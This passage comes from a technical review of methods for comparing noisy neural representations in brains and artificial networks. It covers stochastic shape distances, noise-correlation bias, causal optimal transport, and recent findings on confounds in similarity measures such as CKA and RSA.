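where CKD is the true distance. The bound shrinks at the same rate however complex the stimuli are, so natural images do not require vastly more data than simple gratings. It also shows why collecting only more stimuli eventually stops helping. With 100 neurons from each system, going from 100 to 10,000 stimuli lowers $\epsilon$ only from 0.03 to 0.02. Doubling both the stimuli and the neurons lowers it to 0.015. Tests on trained networks and recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques agreed with the predicted pattern, and Xiong and colleagues recommend roughly equal numbers of neurons and stimuli.

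If noise is independent across neurons, one presentation of each stimulus is enough for an unbiased estimate, because the estimator only multiplies responses of different neurons. Noise correlations break this. When two neurons respond on the same trial, their shared noise looks like signal covariance. For responses averaged over $L$ repeats, two neurons with signal covariance $s$ and noise covariance $c$ contribute on average

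$$\left(s+\frac{c}{L}\right)^2$$

instead of $s^2$. If $s$ is 0.2 and $c$ is 0.1, the correct contribution is 0.04, but one presentation gives 0.09, an average over two gives 0.0625, and an average over ten gives 0.044. Recording more neurons or stimuli does not help, because every additional pair of neurons has the same kind of error. The bias can also go the other way. With $s=-0.2$, one presentation gives 0.01. Correlated noise can therefore make two systems look either more or less similar than they are.

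Two presentations per stimulus are enough to remove the bias completely. Xiong and colleagues take one neuron's responses from the first presentation and the other neuron's from the second, then swap the presentations and average the two results. In each product, the two neurons' noise comes from different trials, so the noise product averages to zero, as in the crossnobis estimator. Averaging each neuron's responses over the two presentations first would not remove the bias completely. If the researcher recorded the two systems separately, only the comparisons within each system need this treatment.

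The method requires stable responses and noise that is independent across presentations, so slow fluctuations or drift between the two presentations would reintroduce a bias. Many large datasets include only one presentation of each image, which makes the split impossible. Xiong and colleagues expect the bias to be negligible when the noise is nearly uncorrelated across neurons, but a researcher cannot check this from single presentations because they do not separate noise correlations from signal correlations.

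## Comparing the noise itself across animals and networks

Two animals can have the same matrix of d-primes and very different noise. In the two-neuron example, whitening moved the average responses to stimuli A, B and C and made the noise isotropic. A second animal whose actual responses match the first animal's whitened responses has the same d-primes as the first, but its noise is uncorrelated. The Bhattacharyya and Jeffreys measures are also the same for both animals, because an invertible linear transformation of the responses doesn't change these measures.

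This is the right behavior for a study of discriminability. A researcher who wants to know whether age, species or training changes the noise needs another comparison. They can't subtract one covariance matrix from the other, because the neurons of one animal have no known counterparts in the other.

### From average responses to whole distributions

For average responses, Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, solved the problem of missing counterparts by rotation. The average responses to $K$ stimuli form a set of $K$ points in each animal. The researcher rotates one set, or reflects it, until it lies as close as possible to the other. The distance that remains is the Procrustes shape distance:

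$$d=\min_{Q}\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\mu_k-Q\nu_k\rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$ are the two animals' average responses to stimulus $k$, and $Q$ is any rotation or reflection. Shape distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so a researcher can use them to cluster animals or to predict an animal's properties from its nearest neighbors. *Quantifying Differences in Neural Population Activity With Shape Metrics* applies them to mice and non-human primates that navigated, viewed images or made decisions.

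Duong and colleagues extend the idea to noise in *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks*. Their stochastic shape distance replaces each point with the whole distribution of responses to that stimulus:

1. Give both systems the same number of dimensions, for example by keeping the leading principal components of each, and center the responses.
2. Choose a rotation and apply it to all the response distributions of the second system.
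3. For each stimulus, measure the mismatch between the first system's distribution and the rotated distribution of the second.
4. Average the squared mismatches over the stimuli and take the square root.
5. Search for the rotation that makes the result smallest.

The same rotation must apply to every stimulus, and to both the averages and the noise. The researcher must allow only rotations because, with any invertible linear map allowed, the whitening matrix would turn the first animal above into the second, and the distance between them would be zero.

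### Wasserstein and energy distance

The mismatch in the third step can be a Wasserstein distance. Imagine the first cloud of responses as a pile of sand that someone has to reshape into the second. The Wasserstein distance is the root-mean-square distance that the sand travels under the most economical plan. For two Gaussian distributions it has a formula:

$$W^2=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\left[\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\,\Sigma_2\,\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right]$$

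The first term compares the averages and the second compares the covariances. When the two noise clouds have the same axes, the second term is the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations along those axes. Duong and colleagues multiply the first term by a weight $\alpha$ and the second by $2-\alpha$. The distance compares only the averages when $\alpha=2$ and only the covariances when $\alpha=0$, and it is the ordinary Wasserstein distance when $\alpha=1$.

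Suppose two neurons, one from each of two animals, have the same average response to each stimulus but noise standard deviations of 1 and 3. The averages contribute nothing to the Wasserstein distance and the covariance term is (3 − 1)² = 4, so the distance is 2.

With two neurons, the rotation matters. Suppose that two stimuli have the averages (5, 0) and (−5, 0) in both animals, measured from the center. The noise has standard deviations of 3 and 1 along the two axes in the first animal, and of 1 and 3 in the second. A quarter turn would match the noise perfectly, but it would move each average about 7 units away from the same stimulus's average in the other animal. With $\alpha=1$ it is best not to rotate, which leaves a covariance term of 4 + 4 = 8 and a distance of 2.83. The table also gives the distances between the two animals with equal d-primes.

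| Weight | One neuron, unequal variances | Two neurons, noise axes swapped | Animals with equal d-primes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=2$, averages only | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| $\alpha=1$, both | 2.00 | 2.83 | 1.29 |
| $\alpha=0$, covariances only | 2.83 | 0 | 0.92 |

In the middle column, both extreme settings miss an important difference between the animals. Their averages and the shapes of their noise clouds are the same, but the noise points along the signal in the first animal, where d-prime is 3.3, and across it in the second, where d-prime is 10.

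The Gaussian formula uses only averages and covariances. A neuron that switches between two levels of activity and a neuron with bell-shaped noise would therefore be at distance zero if their means and variances agreed. The energy distance, the other option that Duong and colleagues offer, compares the full distributions. In its usual form it is

$$E^2=2\,\mathrm{E}\lVert r-s\rVert-\mathrm{E}\lVert r-r'\rVert-\mathrm{E}\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

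where $r$ and $r'$ are independent responses of the first system to a stimulus, and $s$ and $s'$ are independent responses of the second. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, and a researcher can estimate it directly from pairs of trials. For the single neurons with standard deviations of 1 and 3, it is 0.73.

### Why Kullback-Leibler and Hellinger measures do not fit

A distance between systems should still make sense when the noise is very small, since many artificial networks have little or none. Suppose the average responses of two networks to a stimulus are 2 units apart, those of another pair are 0.5 apart, and the noise in every network has a standard deviation of 0.01. The Kullback-Leibler divergences are 20,000 and 1,250, and both go to infinity as the noise vanishes. The Hellinger distance and total variation, which is half the area between two probability densities,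 are practically 1 for both pairs because the responses barely overlap in either. The Wasserstein distances are 2 and 0.5 at any noise level, and without noise the stochastic shape distance becomes the Procrustes distance between the responses. The Kullback-Leibler divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions and violates the triangle inequality, so nearest-neighbor methods would lose their guarantees.

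The same property makes the Wasserstein distance a poor measure of discriminability. If two response distributions have averages 2 apart and equal noise, the distance is 2 whether the standard deviation is 0.1 or 10, although the best decoder is almost always right in the first case and right on only 54% of trials in the second. The distance is also 2 when the averages are equal and the standard deviations are 1 and 3, or 11 and 13, although the best decoder is right on 74% of trials for the first pair and 54% for the second. Ye and Wei use the Jeffreys divergence to compare two stimuli within one system, where the overlap between the distributions is what matters. The Wasserstein distance is also in units of activity, so it changes when spike counts are converted to spikes per second.

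### Toy networks that differ only in their noise

Duong and colleagues first tested their stochastic shape distance on 99 artificial "networks" of two neurons each. All the networks had the same average responses, spaced along a diagonal line, but they differed in the scale and correlation of their noise. A measure that compares only average responses would place all 99 at the same point. The stochastic shape distance recovered the two-dimensional layout of scale and correlation.

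Representational similarity analysis with the Mahalanobis distance failed to distinguish these networks because all the averages lie on one line, so only the noise variance along that line affects d-prime. For noise variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance along the line is $\sigma^2(1+\rho)$, so a network with variance 1 and correlation 0.5 has the same matrix as a network with variance 1.5 and no correlation. The matrices of the remaining networks differ only by a scale factor, which does not affect the usual scores for comparing matrices.

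Comparing only the covariances also failed. A 90-degree rotation turns a positive noise correlation into an equally strong negative one, so rotating the responses removes the difference unless the average responses constrain the rotation.

### Thirty-one mice

The test on real brains used spike recordings from the primary visual cortex of 31 mice, which saw six gratings and 119 natural scenes, each 50 times. The number of neurons per recording ranged from 19 to 110, so Duong and colleagues reduced each recording to 19 principal components. They estimated the covariances with shrinkage.

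Differences in covariance between mice were about as large as differences in average responses, and the two were only weakly correlated across pairs of mice, so comparing only the averages would have missed much of the variation between animals. The covariances differed more than the averages for gratings, but less for natural scenes.

The contrast between gratings and scenes cannot be attributed to visual cortex alone, because a rotation can line up a few points much more easily than many. For two unrelated sets of random averages in 19 dimensions, the best rotation removes more than 90% of the squared distance between them with six stimuli, but only about a third with 119. Differences in averages should therefore be smaller for the gratings even if the mice vary just as much. Fewer stimuli also make covariances easier to align, but probably to a lesser degree, since each covariance extends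 over many dimensions. Repeating the analysis with six scenes at a time would be a fairer comparison.

### Networks with noise

A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses each image into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, usually a Gaussian, and then reconstructs the image from a random draw. The network outputs the distribution's mean and covariance directly, so they don't have to be estimated from repeated trials. Duong and colleagues compared 1,800 such networks, which make about 1.6 million pairs, all trained on simple drawings of shapes. They used six variants of the method at six strengths of regularization, with 50 random starting points for each combination.

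In the trained networks, the averages differed more between networks than the covariances did, as with natural scenes in the mice. In the untrained networks, the covariances differed more, as with gratings in the mice. Both groups of networks received the same kind of input, so the number of stimuli can't explain this reversal. It is less clear whether the reversal is related to the one in the mice, since the resemblance rests on a single ratio that many things could change.

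Duong and colleagues also used each network's nearest neighbors in the space of stochastic shapes to predict its attributes, such as its training settings. For some attributes, the predictions were more accurate with distances that included the covariances than with distances between averages. This is good evidence that the covariances carry information about how a network was trained, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about what a brain reads out.

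The last collection was 339 ResNet-18 image-recognition networks. Most were trained on images with random noise added to a square patch, a technique meant to make networks robust. The patch size and noise strength varied between networks. The networks are deterministic, so Duong and colleagues added noise to the test images and let it pass through the layers. The measured distances therefore depend partly on the noise they chose. Comparing only averages and comparing only covariances gave clearly different maps of the networks, and the maps also changed with the strength of the test noise.

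### Too few trials and too few neurons

Errors in the estimated covariances make two systems look more different than they are. Suppose two animals have identical noise, with variance 1 in each of 19 dimensions, and are each recorded for 50 trials per stimulus. Without shrinkage, estimation error adds about 0.8 to the averages term of the squared Wasserstein distance and about 3.9 to the covariance term. As with the Bhattacharyya distance, the error in the covariance term grows faster than the error in the averages term as dimensions are added. Shrinkage reduces the covariance error but may make all the animals' noise look alike.

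The number of recorded neurons can also create differences. If every pair of neurons has a noise correlation of 0.1 and every neuron has variance 1, the largest noise dimension has a variance of 2.8 in a recording of 19 neurons and 11.9 in a recording of 110. Reducing both recordings to 19 components does not remove this difference. Unless the researcher rescales the responses or draws equal numbers of neurons from each animal, part of the distance between two animals reflects how many neurons were recorded in each.

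Even shape distances between average responses are hard to estimate. In *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) found that when an experiment shows only some of the possible stimuli, the rotation that best aligns the two sets of averages also fits chance similarities between them. The usual estimate of the distance is therefore too small, especially when the systems really differ. Noise biases the covariance term in the opposite direction. In the worst case, halving the error takes four times as many stimuli. Keeping the same accuracy with twice as many neurons takes at least twice as many stimuli and, by their upper bound, at most four times as many.

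One proposed estimator lets the researcher cap the bias by accepting more random error. It was tested on calcium recordings from the visual cortex of seven mice that had seen about 2,800 natural images twice. The test used the 80 neurons with the clearest signals in each recording, divided into two groups of 40, and measured similarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Comparison | Images | Usual estimate | New estimate |
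|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, different images (true value 0) | 400 | Too high | Near 0 |
| One group with itself on another trial (true value 1) | 400 | Near 1 | Too low, with an interval covering almost the whole range |
| Two groups, same images | 400 | Higher than the new estimate | Near 0.5, interval from 0 to 1 |
| Two groups, same images | About 2,800 | – | Probably between 0.25 and 0.75 |

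So 400 images provided almost no information about how similar two groups of well-tuned neurons were, and the usual estimate did not reveal this. Xiong and colleagues later proved that the squared Procrustes distance has no unbiased estimator. Their centered kernel distance has one, but it compares only average responses. Pospisil and colleagues also do not address the similarity of the noise. A stochastic shape distance includes the same search over rotations and adds a covariance for every stimulus, so there is little reason to expect it to need less data. Computing the distance between two halves of one animal's trials would at least show how much of a reported distance is estimation error.

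### Noise that unfolds over time

A network's activity also changes during a trial, partly because its neurons drive each other and partly because of outside input. The average activity can't separate the two causes. In a linear model, the activity at each step is a matrix $A$ times the previous activity, plus an input $b$ and fresh noise with covariance $N$. The noise covariance $P$ then follows

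$$P(t)=A\,P(t-1)\,A^{T}+N$$

in which the input $b$ does not appear. Lipshutz, Nejatbakhsh and Williams (2024), in *Disentangling recurrent neural dynamics with stochastic representational geometry*, used this to compare the internal dynamics of noisy systems with stochastic shape distances, treating each time point as if it were a separate stimulus.

The approach fails if the fresh noise also differs between systems. Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024, *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*) built three systems with different internal dynamics: one settles into either of two states, one can rest anywhere along a line, and one always returns to a single point. They tuned the input and the noise so that all three had the same averages and covariances at every moment, which makes the stochastic shape distance between them zero.

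What still differs is how activity at one moment predicts activity at a later one. Their causal optimal transport distance compares the covariances across all pairs of time points, and matches the trajectories of two systems without using information from the future. They illustrate it with two neurons that both start at zero and end at a random level with standard deviation 1.5. The first makes a small random step, with standard deviation 0.5, and then triples it. The second stays silent until the last moment and then jumps. At each single time point their distributions are similar, and the stochastic shape distance is only 0.5. As the first neuron's early step gets smaller, this distance goes to zero, while the causal distance stays at 1.5 or more, because even a tiny early step reveals where the first neuron will end up. (Nejatbakhsh and colleagues define the weight $\alpha$ the other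 way round, so that 0 compares only the averages.)

In a model of the motor cortex, activity builds up before a reach in a direction that doesn't drive the muscles, then rotates into one that does. When the preparatory activity was weak, the stochastic shape distance hardly separated this system from one with only movement activity, but the causal distance distinguished the two.

The advantage was smaller in a test on two image generators that turn random noise into pictures step by step. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues gave each generator ten prompts, such as "bird" and "car", and recorded 60 trajectories for each of three random seeds per prompt. The average trajectories could not be used to tell the prompts apart, because they looked much the same for every prompt when decoded into images. Under both the stochastic shape distance and the causal distance, the trajectories grouped by prompt and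 the two generators were similar, so the covariances at single moments were already enough.

The causal distance also needs far more data. With 10 dimensions and 50 time points, the covariances at single moments have 2,750 separate entries in total, and the covariance across all moments has 125,250. When there are too few trials to estimate every entry, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues suggest assuming linear dynamics or covariances that change smoothly over time.

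## Comparing brains with artificial networks that have no noise of their own

Most artificial networks respond identically every time they receive the same image, so each image produces a single point in the response space instead of a cloud. D-prime grows without limit as the noise shrinks to zero, so an ideal observer could distinguish any two of the network's responses that differ at all.

To describe discriminability with the distances in a noiseless network, a researcher has to assume some noise, and that assumption can determine which stimuli count as similar. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) measured how many images a linear decoder can separate per network feature. For unaltered images, every network without noise scored 2, the maximum, so the measure could not distinguish between these networks.

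### A change of scale that the next layer can undo

Suppose a layer has two units. Stimulus B differs from A by 1 in the first unit, and C differs from A by 1 in the second. With independent noise of variance 1 in each unit, the pairs A-B and A-C both have a d-prime of 1 and an accuracy of 69%.

Tripling the first unit's output changes accuracy only if the noise is added after the scaling. A and B are then 3 standard deviations apart and accuracy for that pair rises to 93%, while accuracy for A and C stays at 69%. If the noise is added before the scaling, it triples along with the signal, and accuracy stays at 69% for both pairs.

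| Pair | Original layer | First unit tripled, noise added afterwards | First unit tripled, noise added before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 69% | 93% | 69% |
| A and C | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| B and C | 76% | 94% | 76% |

The last column matches the original layer because an invertible linear transformation of the responses and their noise does not change d-prime, as shown earlier.

The network's output does not determine the scale of its hidden units' responses. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) uses this property of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 leaves the network's output the same for every image. Duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies also leaves the output the same, but it doubles the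 unit's contribution to every squared distance. In a network with 1,024 hidden units that recognized handwritten digits, Braun and colleagues reshaped the hidden responses to 1,024 images so that together they formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

Braun and colleagues proved that input noise in two-layer linear networks doesn't favor any particular scale of the hidden responses, because the resulting error depends only on the overall map from input to output. Noise in the connections does favor some scales, because it adds an error that grows with the sum of the squared hidden responses and the squared outgoing weights. For one unit with an input of 1, weights of 1 and 1 give a sum of 2, while weights of 3 and 1/3 produce the same output but give a sum of 9.1. In these linear networks, minimizing the error from noisy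 connections leaves only one possible matrix of similarities between stimuli. Synapses are noisy too, so brains may face a similar pressure. A network trained with neither connection noise nor a penalty on large weights may have an arbitrary scale.

### Choosing a noise for the network

Using the Euclidean distance amounts to assuming isotropic noise in the units. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2016), in *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*, explain that if the noise is isotropic in two systems, or whitening has made it so, equal distances mean that any decoder that can rotate its input can extract the same information from both. The researcher also doesn't need to choose a noise level, because changing it only multiplies all distances by a constant, which doesn't affect the usual scores. But the result depends on the arbitrary scale of each unit.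 The brain's distances are also often in units of measured noise, while the network's are not.

Another option is to add noise to the image and let it pass through the network, as in the earlier comparison of 339 image-recognition networks. If the noise is weak and has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel, its covariance in the layer is

$$\Sigma=\sigma^2DD^{T}$$

where $D$ again holds the slopes of the units' responses with respect to the pixels. Rescaling or duplicating a unit then makes no difference to discriminability. The drawback is clearest in a linear layer with an inverse. Such a layer transforms signal and noise together, so every pair of images has the same d-prime as in the raw pixels. With input noise alone, the matrix shows which information a layer has lost, but not how the layer has rearranged what remains. Brains also add noise at later stages, so this assumption is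 probably too simple for most of the visual cortex.

Noise can instead arise in the units. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* mentions several kinds of networks with random responses, including Bayesian networks, generative models such as the variational autoencoders described earlier, and networks trained with random noise for regularization. The best-known method of the last kind is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. If half the units stay on and their outputs are doubled to compensate, a unit with output $h$ gives either 0 or $2h$, so its standard deviation is $h$. Tripling the unit's output also triples this noise, which removes the dependence on scale.

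But dropout noise is far from Gaussian. Suppose a unit's output is 10 for one stimulus and 11 for another. With 50% dropout, it gives 0 or 20 for the first and 0 or 22 for the second. D-prime is about 0.1, which would imply an accuracy of 52% if the noise were Gaussian, but a decoder with its threshold at 21 is right on 75% of trials. Developers also normally turn dropout off after training, so the network people use doesn't have this noise.

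A researcher can also add noise to a network's features to match the noise in neural recordings. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) compared networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that saw 1,960 images. They matched the noise in this way, and also matched the number of network features to the number of recording sites. These corrections greatly affected the results. With them, the best networks of the time supported object recognition as well as the recorded neurons did, while older models of the visual system did much worse.

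Dapello and colleagues built noise into the network itself, using a version of ResNet50 whose first stage imitates primary visual cortex. One variant had noise fitted to primate neurons, and another had Gaussian noise. The noise was present during both training and testing, so the later layers could adapt to it. In similar networks for speech, an intermediate noise level gave the best resistance to adversarial changes in the sound. Training with noise affects what a network learns, so the representational distances measured in it describe a different network from the original.

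Fitted noise has two other limitations. Network units have no known counterparts among the neurons, so a researcher can give the network the typical relationship between variance and mean, but not the noise correlation of a particular pair of neurons. Recordings also mix neural noise with measurement noise, so the fitted noise may include noise from the equipment.

The options differ in how strongly they depend on a unit's scale. The table shows how a unit's contribution to the squared distance, in units of the noise, changes when its output triples. For Poisson noise, the table uses the Bhattacharyya distance as the squared distance.

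| Assumed noise | Contribution after tripling the output |
|---|---|
| Equal variance in every unit | 9 times as large |
| Poisson | 3 times as large |
| Dropout | Unchanged |
| Noise in the input only | Unchanged |

### Simulating the measurement

A network can also fail to match a brain recording because the recording has changed the distances between stimuli. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen dealt with this by simulating how fMRI would measure the network. In their worst-case example, each stimulus has one bar on the left and one on the right, and each bar is horizontal or vertical. Neurons that prefer different orientations sit close together, so a voxel averages over them and hardly registers a change of orientation. Two stimuli that differ in orientation on both sides are therefore the furthest apart in the neurons' responses but among the closest in the voxel responses.

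To test the remedy, they treated each of five AlexNet layers as a possible brain. The simulated voxels averaged over nearby image positions and visual features, as in Schütt and colleagues' later simulations. For each layer, they generated noisy data from 500 voxels in each of 12 simulated participants who saw 92 photographs. They then tried to identify the layer from the data. They did not tell the analysis with a measurement model how widely the voxels averaged, and instead had it try 20 possible widths.

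| Analysis | Layers identified correctly in the group of 12 |
|---|---|
| Standard comparison of matrices, no measurement model | 3 of 5 |
| Probabilistic comparison, no measurement model | 2 of 5 |
| Probabilistic comparison, with measurement model | 5 of 5 |

With the measurement model, the analysis also identified 58 of the 60 individual datasets correctly. Without it, the probabilistic version gave the third layer a probability near 1 even when the data came from the second, fourth or fifth layer. Two matrices from the same layer with different amounts of averaging often differed more than two matrices from different layers.

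The simulated voxels followed the same rules as the measurement model, and Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen had not yet tried the method on real fMRI data. The measurement model also does not add the noise that the network lacks. They computed the network's matrix from noise-free simulated voxels and adjusted only its overall scale to fit the measured crossnobis distances. If the noise in a real recording is correlated across voxels, whitening changes the measured distances but not the predicted ones. A measurement model helps test whether a network could have produced the recorded distances, but it does not show how well the network itself can discriminate the stimuli.

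### What similarity scores assume about a readout

Some common similarity scores contain an assumption about noise that doesn't appear in their formulas. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that these scores measure how well the best linear readouts of two systems agree.

Let $X$ hold the average responses of one system, with a row for each of $M$ stimuli and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's mean. A decoding task assigns a number to every stimulus, and the list of these numbers is $z$. The readout is the weighted sum $Xw$. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximize

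$$\frac1M z^{T}Xw-\frac12w^{T}Gw$$

The first term rewards agreement with the target, and the second penalizes large weights in a way that depends on the matrix $G$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w=\frac1MG^{-1}X^{T}z$, so the readout is

$$Xw=K_Xz,\qquad K_X=\frac1M XG^{-1}X^{T}$$

The other system has a readout $K_Yz$ for the same task, and the inner product of the two readouts measures their agreement. If the entries of $z$ are random, uncorrelated and of unit variance, the average agreement over tasks is

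$$\mathrm{E}\left[z^{T}K_XK_Yz\right]=\mathrm{tr}(K_XK_Y)$$

Dividing by the corresponding value for each system compared with itself gives a score between 0 and 1. When $G$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, this score is linear CKA, whose relation to whitened distances was described earlier. When $G$ is the covariance $C_X$ of the average responses across stimuli, the score is the average squared correlation from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of each system's responses that correlate best with each other.

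Harvey and colleagues interpret the penalty as discouraging both strong synapses and activity in the readout neuron. It can also represent noise, because independent noise of variance $\lambda$ in every unit adds $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the readout's mean squared error. This is the penalty in ridge regression and corresponds to $G=C_X+\lambda I$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the score becomes the one from CCA, which weights the directions of response space as if there were no noise. As $\lambda$ grows, $C_X$ becomes negligible relative to $\lambda I$ and the score approaches CKA, which weights the directions as if isotropic noise were much stronger than the signal.

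In the scaling example, CKA between the responses to A, B and C before and after tripling the first unit is 0.85. CCA is 1, because it is invariant to every invertible linear transformation. But CCA is also 1 for any two systems whose responses vary in at least $M-1$ independent dimensions, however unrelated the systems are. A layer with thousands of units usually meets this condition when the experiment has only a few hundred images, so assuming no noise can make the comparison meaningless.

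A researcher who knows the noise covariance $\Sigma$ of one system can use it in the penalty in place of $\lambda I$. When the noise is strong, the score then becomes CKA computed from whitened responses. The researcher still has to assume a covariance for the network.

Averaging over tasks also requires an assumption about how much each task counts. With uncorrelated targets, a task that gives opposite values to two nearly identical photographs counts as much as any other. Harvey and colleagues suggest that targets varying smoothly across stimuli, or a fixed set of relevant tasks, could be more suitable. They also prove that two systems with a small Procrustes distance, after suitable normalization, must have similar readouts on average. Systems with similar average readouts can still have a large Procrustes distance if they differ in many dimensions, so the Procrustes distance is a stricter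 test.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) uses fixed tasks, each of which is to tell apart two of eight object categories. For each task, they trained a linear discriminant on each system's responses and correlated the two systems' outputs across images of the same category. Their method needs no assumed noise because the covariance in the discriminant describes how responses vary among images of one category. It therefore measures how well a system separates categories, not how well it distinguishes two particular images.

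The neural data came from 100 neurons in each of two macaques as they viewed 3,200 images. The monkeys' outputs had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other, after a correction for unreliable estimates. Forty-three networks trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs had an average correlation of 0.29 with the monkeys, and the networks that were more accurate on ImageNet matched the monkeys less well. One pair of monkeys is a weak basis for a benchmark, but the gap is large, and the comparison has the advantage of using a task that the brain performs.

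### Training data affect how well networks agree

Researchers sometimes take agreement between independently trained networks as a sign that the networks have found the same solution, perhaps one that brains share. Three papers from May 2026 show different problems with inferring shared function from similarity scores. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied how agreement depends on the training data. The noise in their study is in that data, not in the networks' responses.

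They trained pairs of identical networks on independent samples from the same source. In the simplest case, the correct answer was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the networks were linear with one hidden layer. Let $S$ be the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise, and $\alpha$ the number of training examples divided by the number of inputs. Umar and Laio derive the correlation between the input weights that the two networks learn:

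$$\rho=\begin{cases}\dfrac{S}{S+1/(\alpha-1)} & \alpha>1\\[2ex]\dfrac{\alpha S}{S+1/(1-\alpha)} & \alpha<1\end{cases}$$

The table gives some values.

| Training examples per input | $S=1$ | $S=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Agreement vanishes when the number of examples equals the number of inputs. Each network then has just enough freedom to fit every example exactly, including the noise, so its weights mostly reflect the noise in its own sample.

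Umar and Laio measured agreement in other networks by testing how well the nearest neighbors of a stimulus in one network predict its distances in another. Simulations of linear networks with 200 inputs, repeated 50 times, matched the theory. ReLU networks followed the same pattern, although their agreement did not fall to zero. In the most realistic test, two networks learned to recognize objects in separate sets of 100 to 25,000 photographs. Replacing some labels with random ones reduced their agreement, which was again lowest near the point where the networks could just fit the training set.

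Umar and Laio report that the linear networks with more training examples than inputs had the same error on new data at different noise levels, although agreement between networks differed. They did not compare any network with a brain. But if resemblance to a brain depends on training data in a similar way, a difference in score between two architectures is hard to interpret unless both had the same amount and quality of data. Low agreement between two networks also does not show that the task has several good solutions, since both may have learned from too few examples.

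### Equivalent codes with different matrices

In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show that two systems can do the same job equally well and still have different matrices. Their simplest example has four neurons that respond to a direction, such as that of a moving object. The neurons' preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart, and each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The first neuron's preferred direction can be any angle $\varphi$, which sets the other three.

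With stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and $\varphi$ at 0, each stimulus activates one neuron, and every pair of responses is 1.41 apart. If $\varphi$ is 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons equally. Responses to opposite stimuli are still 1.41 apart, but responses to neighboring stimuli are only 1 apart. The matrix changes because rotating the preferred directions does not simply rotate the responses in the four-dimensional space.

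With isotropic noise of unit variance, the best decoder distinguishes neighboring stimuli on 76% of trials for one population and 69% for the other. The matrices therefore correctly reflect how well each population distinguishes these four stimuli. For stimuli at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees, the two populations' accuracies are swapped. Over all directions, the populations perform equally well if every direction is equally common and equally important.

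Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that this equivalence still holds under noise that depends on the stimulus only through the average response, as Poisson noise does. Assuming realistic noise for the network therefore does not remove the problem. The equivalence fails when the task treats some directions differently from others, for example if upright objects matter more than tilted ones.

The effect also appeared in trained networks. The researchers trained 1,000 autoencoders to reproduce 180 rotated versions of a handwritten Japanese character. They analyzed networks with 15 active hidden units and estimated each network's $\varphi$ from its responses. The similarity of a network's responses to two images 25 degrees apart had a correlation of 0.76 with the absolute value of $\varphi$, but the quality of its reproductions had a correlation of only 0.03. CKA between two networks was lower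 when their values of $\varphi$ differed more, with a correlation of −0.91.

A large population reduces the effect if its neurons respond to broad, overlapping ranges. For neurons that each cover half of the circle, the similarity of two stimuli 90 degrees apart can vary by

$$\frac2n\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of neurons and a multiple of 4. This is 0.5 for 4 neurons, 0.025 for 16 and less than 0.001 for 100. Narrow tuning brings the variation back. So can learning: in one simulation, 15 neurons gradually converged on only four preferred directions.

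Similarity matrices from three widely used image models also changed as the researchers rotated the test images, but nobody has shown that those models' responses are functionally equivalent in the same sense. Nobody knows how often this problem affects real comparisons, but because of it, a low similarity score between a network and a brain area is not enough to conclude that they perform different functions. Testing many stimuli across the whole range would help, because a researcher could then check whether shifting the stimuli makes the matrices agree.

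### Matching matrices with different neurons

High scores have the opposite problem. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained 20 networks to recognize handwritten digits in the usual way and another 20 with an additional objective that pushed the hidden units to specialize in single digits. Both groups recognized about 98.5% of digits. They then compared the ordinary networks with one another and with the specialized networks.

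| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialized units |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of dissimilarity matrices | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes fit | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of the units' organization | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The differences in the first three rows are not statistically significant. The fourth row compares how units are arranged when each is plotted as a point whose position depends on its responses to the stimuli. This arrangement shows whether units fall into separate groups or form a continuum, which the dissimilarity matrix does not show.

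That is unsurprising. The difference in accuracy on blurred digits is small, but it is more informative because it shows that networks with matching matrices for one set of images can behave differently on another.

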